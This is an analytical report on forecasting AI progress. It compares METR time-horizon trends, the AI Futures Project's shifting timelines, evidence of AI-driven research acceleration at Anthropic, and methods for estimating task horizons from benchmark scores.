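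Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year. If that means a working year of 2,000 hours, it is 10.7 doublings away. If each doubling took four months, his estimate of the current doubling time, AI would reach that horizon in 43 months, in September 2029. His median forecast in spring 2026 was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, because he expected doublings to get faster.

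The inputs can move the date just as much. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had previously required a horizon of three years and assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. With steady doublings, those values would put the date in late 2031. The new doubling time is based on METR's measurements, but he lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody has measured how long an agent's horizon must be before a company can do without its programmers, so the requirement is a guess, and doubling it means the horizon must double once more.

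### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The second then takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and the first n together take

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 40 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of them, which never happens if every doubling takes the same time.

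The table gives the waiting times starting from an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, assuming the first doubling takes four months and there is no other speed-up.

| 80% horizon to reach | Steady doublings | Each 6% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 29 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 43 months | 32 months | 27 months |
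| 125 working years | 71 months | 44 months | 34 months |
| No limit | Never | 67 months | 40 months |

The dates forecast under the three assumptions span eight months for a one-month horizon and three years for a 125-year horizon. Whether the last row has a date depends on whether the doubling time stays steady or shrinks.

The main argument that doubling times will shrink is that an AI able to do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the horizon must grow faster than that if such an AI is to arrive. The AI Futures Project adds a reason to expect doubling times to shrink gradually. Going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may require several new skills, such as keeping notes and revising a plan, but someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

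The argument is sound, and Thomas Kwa of METR accepts that the horizon will probably grow superexponentially at some point, but it doesn't establish when that growth would start or how fast it would be. Each doubling could take 1% less time than the last, or the doubling time could stay steady until horizons reach several years. The premise also requires an AI better than the people in METR's data, who succeeded only about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. An AI that merely matched them would have a short, finite horizon, although many of those people failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length.

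The most influential parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecast is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Kwa found that changing it alone can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Its value is largely a matter of judgement because, as Kwa notes, there is little data to set it with. One of the model's authors replied that with his own settings, making every doubling equally hard gives 2035. He added that the model also allows doublings to get harder, which can delay the date by any amount.

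### The critique of the 2025 model

The model published with *AI 2027* gave a large share of the probability to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was that the superexponential curve gives nearly the same date whatever horizon it starts from. The same problem appears under the table's assumptions. If today's 80% horizon were one second instead of 70 minutes, which is 4,200 times shorter, a one-year horizon would arrive 48 months later with steady doublings, but only nine months later if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

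titotal also objected that the curve didn't match the past. Running it backwards makes each earlier doubling longer: 4.4 months, then 4.9, then 5.5. The 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would then have taken almost ten years, when they really took six years and nine months. Shrinking each doubling by 6% gives about the right total. That is still superexponential growth, but it puts the infinite horizon more than five years away instead of just over three. A curve can therefore bend upwards and agree with the record, but the record limits how sharply it can bend, unless something new has happened recently.

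Other objections were that the speed-up from AI research implied an implausible history when titotal ran it backwards, and that a chart the forecasters had circulated didn't show the model's actual curve. Lifland conceded several errors and corrected the model, but continued to defend superexponential growth on conceptual grounds.

The critique significantly undermined the 2025 model's calculations, but it did less to weaken the argument about infinite horizons, because that argument never depended on the code.

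At the end of 2025, the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which tracks effective compute instead of advancing the horizon by calendar time. Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The AI Futures Project says it used time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder would require. AI that helps with research makes algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and better AI arrives sooner. The model makes this feedback explicit and lets users see what happens if compute growth slows, but its forecasts still depend on the growth factor.

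### Medians that moved back and forward

The authors' median forecasts have moved by years within months. The table tracks Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since the new model came out. Its lower half uses a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
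|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Before the recent moves, the group had been pushing its dates back. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group then expected artificial general intelligence between 2029 and 2032. In February 2026, the group graded *AI 2027* and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has superhuman coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

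The measures behind that average vary widely, however. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, points out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. The overall grade mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Higher revenue is evidence of demand, but the scenario's later dates depend on AI speeding up research, which had been furthest behind the predictions.

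Nine months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The biggest reason for this estimate was a METR report on one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If horizons keep their past relation to such an index, doubling its growth rate would halve the horizon's doubling time.

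METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. It puts the rate at roughly twice the old one, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, so some of Anthropic's gain may be specific to Anthropic.

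The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with growth at the old rate before and after it. A jump would bring every later forecast date forward by the same number of months, whereas faster growth would bring distant dates forward by more. The unreleased models are evidence of faster growth, but outsiders can't test them.

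METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae reports that METR also warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration.

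Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with so much, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the 80% is still the judgement of a few researchers who had better access than anyone else outside the company and were unsure how to interpret what they saw.

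### Why twice the progress needs far more than twice the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why making progress twice as fast is much harder than making researchers twice as productive. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Better algorithms and more training compute both raise AI capability, but only algorithmic progress has sped up. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in capability, they must now improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor between two and three.

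Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays fixed, doubling output would take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times.

Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Faster research uses these up sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after some months, keeping up requires around ten times as much labour.

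In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Agreement between two rough guesses therefore adds little support to either.

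Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output rises by less than eightfold. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A gain of more than twofold is compatible with the estimate of about tenfold, but by Cotra's reasoning, only doubling labour would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress.

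### What the AI Futures Project made of it

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's two numbers that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7.) Their previous forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive, from Kokotajlo's version of the model, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

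They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
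| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. A year earlier, they based their forecasts on METR's time horizon, but none of the methods in the table directly extends it.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods depend on Anthropic's measurements or its staff's reports. The last row has a further problem. If the model gave less than 4% probability to what METR seems to have found, the simulations that remain after filtering are ones the authors had thought unlikely for other reasons. Either their earlier assumptions were badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the filtering rules out the second explanation in advance. Requiring the speed-up to have already been 1.2 in May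 2026 also makes the model's date later, because simulations that reach 1.7 by November typically start lower in May and climb more steeply.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. That seems a better reading of the evidence than a confident 2027, since one year of faster progress at one company is a short record to extend.

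### How much compute explains

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use compute to run experiments that test new research ideas, and this research compute could have grown faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because researchers with too little can't find out which of their ideas work.

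Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute. The labour gain alone would speed up progress by a factor of 2.1 (4^0.55) and the extra compute alone by 1.9 (4^0.45), for a combined factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that increase. If the two inputs split METR's 80% in the same proportion, AI's share of the total acceleration falls to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says that the result doesn't depend on this exact formula.

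His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it spent. The dispute is also partly about words, because if better agents led the company to buy more compute, AI was indirectly responsible for that purchase too. But how much of the acceleration came from spending still matters for a forecast, because companies can copy a better agent cheaply, while they have to pay for each further quadrupling of research compute and find the chips and electricity for it. If spending drove half of the acceleration, progress could slow when budgets stop growing so fast, even while agents keep improving.

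### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present the strongest version of the compute view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Because compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

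In a simple version, let g be the yearly growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms improve at a proportional rate, b × g, because developing them takes compute. The horizon then grows at a × (1 + b) × g, where a measures how strongly it responds to effective compute. Halving g halves the horizon's growth rate, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

The model predicts that agents will reach an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the extended trend would suggest, if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which is 8.5 doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take five years at seven months each. With the seven-year delay they would take 12 years, so the horizon would grow at about 40% of the old rate on average.

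The delay depends heavily on the paper's explicit assumption that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster without more compute. The paper shows how late the milestones could be if that process doesn't happen, but it can't count as evidence against the process, which the AI Futures Project expects. The experimental support for proportional growth is also limited, as the paper acknowledges.

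METR's findings at Anthropic fit the theory poorly, because the speed of progress nearly doubled without a matching change in the growth of training compute. If Tadepalli's explanation is right, part of the theory still holds, since research compute produces better algorithms in this model too. The theory would then be right about the cause of progress, but its forecast for 2026 would be wrong because the compute that mattered grew faster than expected.

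In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that growth in compute and human labour also slows over time in its AI Futures Model. A milestone that isn't reached during the period of rapid investment can therefore be delayed by many years, which extends the late end of the forecast. The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to narrow its forecast on average, but evidence against short timelines could widen it.

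In February 2026, METR published Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, whose forecast falls between these positions. The model has far fewer parameters than the AI Futures Model and doesn't use the time horizon. It tracks f, the fraction of AI research that AI has automated, and multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating 50% of the work therefore doubles research labour, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The fraction follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% without reaching it. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032.

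That forecast is easier to check than a required horizon of one year or 125 years, because studies of researchers at work can estimate f directly. It may already be out of date, because a tenfold gain in labour, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, would correspond to an f of about 90% in 2026. If the gain is only a little over twofold, f is just above 50% and a date in the early 2030s remains plausible.

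### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Progress could also slow without any cut in total spending. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade in 2026 or 2027 because that training will by then use a sizable share of compute.

Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If the company raises that share to 10% after one year and close to 100% after two, compute for reinforcement learning grows about 40-fold in each of those years. After that, the share can't rise further, so compute for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the total, fourfold a year. Real companies would stop well short of 100%, so the slowdown would come sooner.

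The argument is convincing about that one source of growth, since no share can keep rising tenfold. But overall progress need not slow, because another source may take over. Anthropic's acceleration in the year the slowdown was due to begin suggests that another source may have taken over there. The post's author still considered the current pace a sign of short timelines, with a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

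### Observations that would favour each side

The best test of the compute explanation would be a period in which agents keep improving but research compute grows no faster than before. If progress stayed at twice its old rate or sped up further, AI labour would be the more likely cause. A return towards the old rate would support the compute explanation given by Tadepalli and by Whitfill and colleagues. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart only if companies published their research compute along with their benchmark scores.

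Repeating METR's assessment would help distinguish a feedback loop from a one-time gain. In the slower version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up from AI rose from a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. The same proportional rise would bring it to 2.4 by May 2027. If it stayed near 1.7, progress would still be fast but would not compound as their earliest dates require. Anthropic's public releases in 2027 should also show whether its unreleased models were improving at a faster rate or had only made another jump.

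Shrinking doubling times will take longer to confirm. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, four doublings take just under 14 months instead of 16. By then the horizon would be 16 times its starting value, compared with 11 times under steady doubling, a difference that can easily fall within the measurement error for a single model. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40, a difference too large for any plausible error in one model's horizon to explain. But starting from a one-hour horizon today, measuring the horizon after ten doublings would require tasks more than 30 times as long as the longest in METR's task suite.

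## Estimating an agent's task length from its other benchmark scores

METR warns that its limited capacity can delay its measurement of a new model or make it skip the model, and its current tasks can't reliably measure a 50% horizon above 16 hours. Developers usually publish scores on other benchmarks the day a model comes out. Some forecasters therefore use models with both kinds of result to work out how benchmark scores relate to horizons, then predict an unmeasured model's horizon from its benchmark scores.

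### Turning scores into hours

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual method, which also underlies the ECI. The team took 1,324 results, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula comes from item response theory, where it is applied to exam questions; here, whole benchmarks replace the questions. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on the same benchmarks. The formula doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets an index combine many benchmarks but makes its units hard to interpret.

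To get back to hours, Ho and colleagues picked about 60% of the models in METR's data at random and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, gets a horizon of about three hours. On the remaining 40% of models, the line explained most of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than assuming the average for every model. That may have been chance in a small sample, since *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) found a fairly close fit on 14 models.

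In this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which gives a doubling time of about four months. Ho and colleagues extended that trend for three years and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably calendar weeks of 168 hours, since the formula converts the forecast capability of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours. Seventeen such weeks would be nearly a year and a half of working time.

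### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex

When Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict the time horizons METR would measure for them. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, because some recent models had few other results, and re-estimated the models' capabilities using ten benchmarks of agent work or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a regression relating the logarithm of METR's time horizons to capability for eight models from 2025. The strongest model got up to twice the weight of the weakest, on the assumption that new models most resemble recent ones.

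Of the two new models, GPT-5.3 Codex had only three benchmark scores and Opus 4.6 had four. Epoch AI requires at least four before it gives a model an ECI score. The only benchmark the two models shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, on which GPT-5.3 Codex did slightly better (65% against 63%). The regression still put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that ranked as the hardest of the ten benchmarks.

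The forecaster didn't believe the regression's estimates, because both companies had probably published their most flattering benchmark results. Anthropic's earlier models had also had slightly shorter task lengths than the regression predicted, while several of OpenAI's had longer ones. The forecaster therefore guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results, including an exceptional score on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting with this extra model lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. As a result, Opus 4.6 got less credit for its ARC-AGI-2 score, which was its best result, and GPT-5.3 Codex got more for its SWE-Bench Pro score. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new scores. Gemini 3.1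 Pro led both, with an estimated task length of 11 hours.

One model's result can change the predicted horizons of other models because a high score can mean either that the model is strong or that the benchmark is easy. If few models have taken the benchmark, one more result can substantially change its estimated difficulty. Suppose that estimate falls by 0.2 on Ho and colleagues' scale. For a model with no other scores, estimated capability also falls by 0.2, which halves its predicted horizon. If the model had four equally informative scores, its predicted horizon would fall by only about 17%.

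Aigazine reported similar predictions that Epoch AI had made from the ECI in December 2025. The table compares both sets of predictions with METR's 50% horizons, as Donahue lists them.

| Model | Source of prediction | Predicted | METR | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECI | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | +31% |
| GPT-5.2 | ECI | 3.5 h | 5.9 h | −40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ECI | 2.6 h | 4.9 h | −47% |
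| GPT-5.3 Codex | Forecaster's guess | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | +42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecaster's guess | 8.7 h | 12.0 h | −27% |

Four of the five predictions fall inside METR's uncertainty intervals, and the one for Opus 4.5 falls just outside. But the predictions were a poor guide to which model was best. Epoch AI's conversion ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of its three models, while METR ranked it last. The forecaster expected the two February models to be nearly equal, but METR found a twofold gap, in the same direction as the first regression, which the forecaster had distrusted.

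The forecast for Opus 4.6 also missed by more than it appears to. The forecaster used figures from before METR (2026) corrected them in March, and in those earlier figures the target was about 14.5 hours.

Epoch AI's conversion had an R² of 0.92 despite errors of 30 to 50%. This is possible because METR's horizons run from minutes to hours, and even a rough line explains most of the variation over such a wide range. Such a line can still be useless for ranking three models released within a month of each other.

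### Five index points per doubling

Forecasters often replace the regression with a rule of thumb. As Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes it, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among METR's models. Epoch AI's guide to the index gives about the same rate for METR's time horizon, but only "at the time of ECI's launch". The doubling time in months is then:

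12 × (points per doubling) / (points per year)

Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At five points per doubling, the horizon would have doubled every 7.5 months before the change and every four months after. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 gives a doubling time of 4.3 months.

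These doubling times are close to METR's, but they aren't independent confirmation of METR's trend, because the conversion from index scores to task lengths is based on METR's data. The index can be used to keep tracking growth after METR's tasks have become too easy.

The rate is easy to reproduce from two models. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Their 50% horizons in Donahue's list are 11 and 203 minutes, so the horizon doubles 4.2 times over 20 points, or once every 4.8 points. The 80% horizons give one doubling every 4.5 points.

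The rule holds less well for models newer than GPT-5. GPT-5.3 Codex scores about six points higher than GPT-5, but its 50% horizon is only 1.7 times as long, which works out to eight points per doubling. Opus 4.6 scores five points higher than GPT-5 and has a horizon 3.5 times as long, or less than three points per doubling. If scores rise 15 points a year, those two rates would mean doubling times of about six months and two months. The 80% horizons give about 12 points per doubling for GPT-5.3 Codex and six for Opus 4.6. Two models are too few to replace the rule, but they are a good reason not to rely on it for any one model.

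The number of index points per doubling of the horizon may also have risen. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, while the growth rate of METR's horizon rose by only 40%. If both figures are right, each doubling of the horizon has taken about a third more index points since then. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI dates the two changes six months apart, but at 6.7 points per doubling instead of five, the implied doubling time would be more than five months instead of four.

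### Estimates beyond METR's longest task

Converting benchmark scores into time horizons is most useful for models whose horizons METR can't measure, but forecasters have little data to check the conversion for those models. Donahue predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by fitting a straight line to 14 models released since o1. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, predicted 40 hours. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. Both lines fit their data closely, with R² values of 0.977 and above 0.99, but their predictions differed by a factor of 2.5.

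METR could test only the 80% horizon properly. It measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview, close to Donahue's prediction of 2.7 hours and well below the consultant's 5.5. The consultant replied in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that Anthropic had calculated its index for the later launch version, which the UK's AI Security Institute had found substantially better on some hacking tests. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the prediction untested. The same post lowered the 50% prediction from 40 hours to 34 without any new evidence about the model's horizon, apparently because Anthropic had recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25.

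Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, also used AECI to estimate how long a task the best models of late 2026 could complete. According to Naam, he estimated 30 to 40 hours. Such a figure is useful only with its success rate, because the consultant's revised 50% and 80% horizons for Mythos Preview differed by a factor of seven.

The longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours, so Todd's estimate extrapolates beyond any length METR has tested. It assumes that each further index point still lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. This requires tasks that take humans longer to keep getting harder for AI at a steady rate, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty does not rise steadily between 2 and 30 minutes. The index also has to be accurate for the newest models, and Donahue quotes Anthropic's caution that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely.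 Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is more than six points wide, so even a perfect conversion from index score to horizon would leave the model's horizon uncertain by a factor of 2.4. Naam disputes whether any such figure describes real work, as a later section discusses.

Another shortcut is to calculate a horizon directly from a different benchmark's scores and human completion times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does this, and excludes benchmarks where doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half the models. Growth rates match across benchmarks much better than the horizons themselves do. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which METR's work inspired, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's recent trend. But its horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, three times METR's, and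 its horizon for GPT-4 is 24 minutes, compared with METR's four.

### A forecast from February 2025

An earlier study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), shows how well a general capability score can predict scores on three agent benchmarks over a year. It first fits a straight line from release date to Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers on the website Chatbot Arena, and then an S-curve from Elo to benchmark score. The first fit uses only the leading models, but the second uses all available models, on the assumption that Elo and benchmark score are related in the same way for leading models as for the rest.

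They chose this method after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and, as in Epoch AI's backtest, used earlier models to predict later ones. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error (root mean square) of 12.5 percentage points for leading models. Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a combined benchmark score instead reduced it to 8.2, but Elo was available for nearly every leading model. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provided little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

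The study made separate forecasts for models running in its own simple agent software and in the best publicly known software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the first but 62% with the second.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best software | Date of 90%, or of expert level for RE-Bench (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
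| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73, where 1 is expert level | – | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was fairly accurate. The best score in Donahue's list by January 2026 was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5. That was six points below the forecast, within the backtest's typical error. Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April, about a month after scores were forecast to reach 90%.

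However, the benchmark turned out to be flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 benchmark problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59% of them, or about one in six problems in the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score of 94% may partly reflect memorization. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the published score well, but these flaws make that weaker evidence that they predicted the underlying ability.

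The RE-Bench forecast was probably too slow. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing four of METR's five RE-Bench tasks on nearly all attempts. METR's pass marks and the study's average score are different measures, but the result suggests that models reached expert level on most of these tasks well before December.

### When training methods change

Every estimate in this section depends on different abilities continuing to improve together. They did in most past models, but a developer can change this by training hard on one kind of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If a company raised its model's ECI score by five points by training for exam-style benchmarks,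 the rule of thumb would double the model's estimated horizon even if the model had become no better at long tasks. Training aimed at long tasks would instead make the estimate too low, which Donahue suspects happened with Opus 4.6.

Pimpale and colleagues gave the same warning about their own forecast. They had fitted it mostly to models that improved through larger initial training runs, just as reasoning models were arriving with OpenAI's o1. They expected the shift to reasoning models to make their forecast too cautious.

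Donahue's estimates for Mythos Preview show how much such a change can matter. A curve fitted to all 19 models gave 27 hours, but the same kind of curve gave 16 hours without the five models from before o1. Dropping older models is sensible if training has changed, but it leaves fewer points to fit. The next change may also go unnoticed until METR has measured several models trained the new way.

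The usual accuracy checks can't reveal this in advance. Donahue left out one recent model at a time and predicted its task length from the others, with a typical error of 9%. But most of those models had both older and newer models in the data that were trained in similar ways, which a new model doesn't have. For Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the set, the fitted line was about 25% too low even when the fit included it.

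## METR's longer and less structured tasks of November 2026

By mid-2026, the best models had solved so much of METR's TH1.1 task suite that METR couldn't tell how far beyond 16 hours the models' horizons went. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on an updated suite, TH2. It includes added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in TH1.1, to test whether horizons are still growing at the same pace. It also includes open-ended tasks that no program can score, to test how well models do work that takes judgement.

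### A horizon of about a working week

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the best horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, since METR normally leads with that figure. If a working week means 40 hours, it is a third longer than the longest task in TH1.1.

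A doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the 4.3 months that METR calculated on TH1.1 for models since 2023 and the 2.9 months it calculated for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes the change look small by comparing the update with an older rate of one doubling every four months, although METR's original headline figure was seven months.

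Claude Opus 4.6 came out seven months before GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how much the time horizon grew between the two models under different estimates for Opus 4.6. METR published the 12-hour estimate, and the others come from the range of plausible values described earlier.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed to reach 40 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 h | 3.0 | 2.3 months |
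| 8 h 20 min | 2.3 | 3.1 months |
| 12 h | 1.7 | 4.0 months |
| 18 h | 1.2 | 6.0 months |

GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but also with much faster or slower growth. If the 3.6-month trend continues from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours around April 2027.

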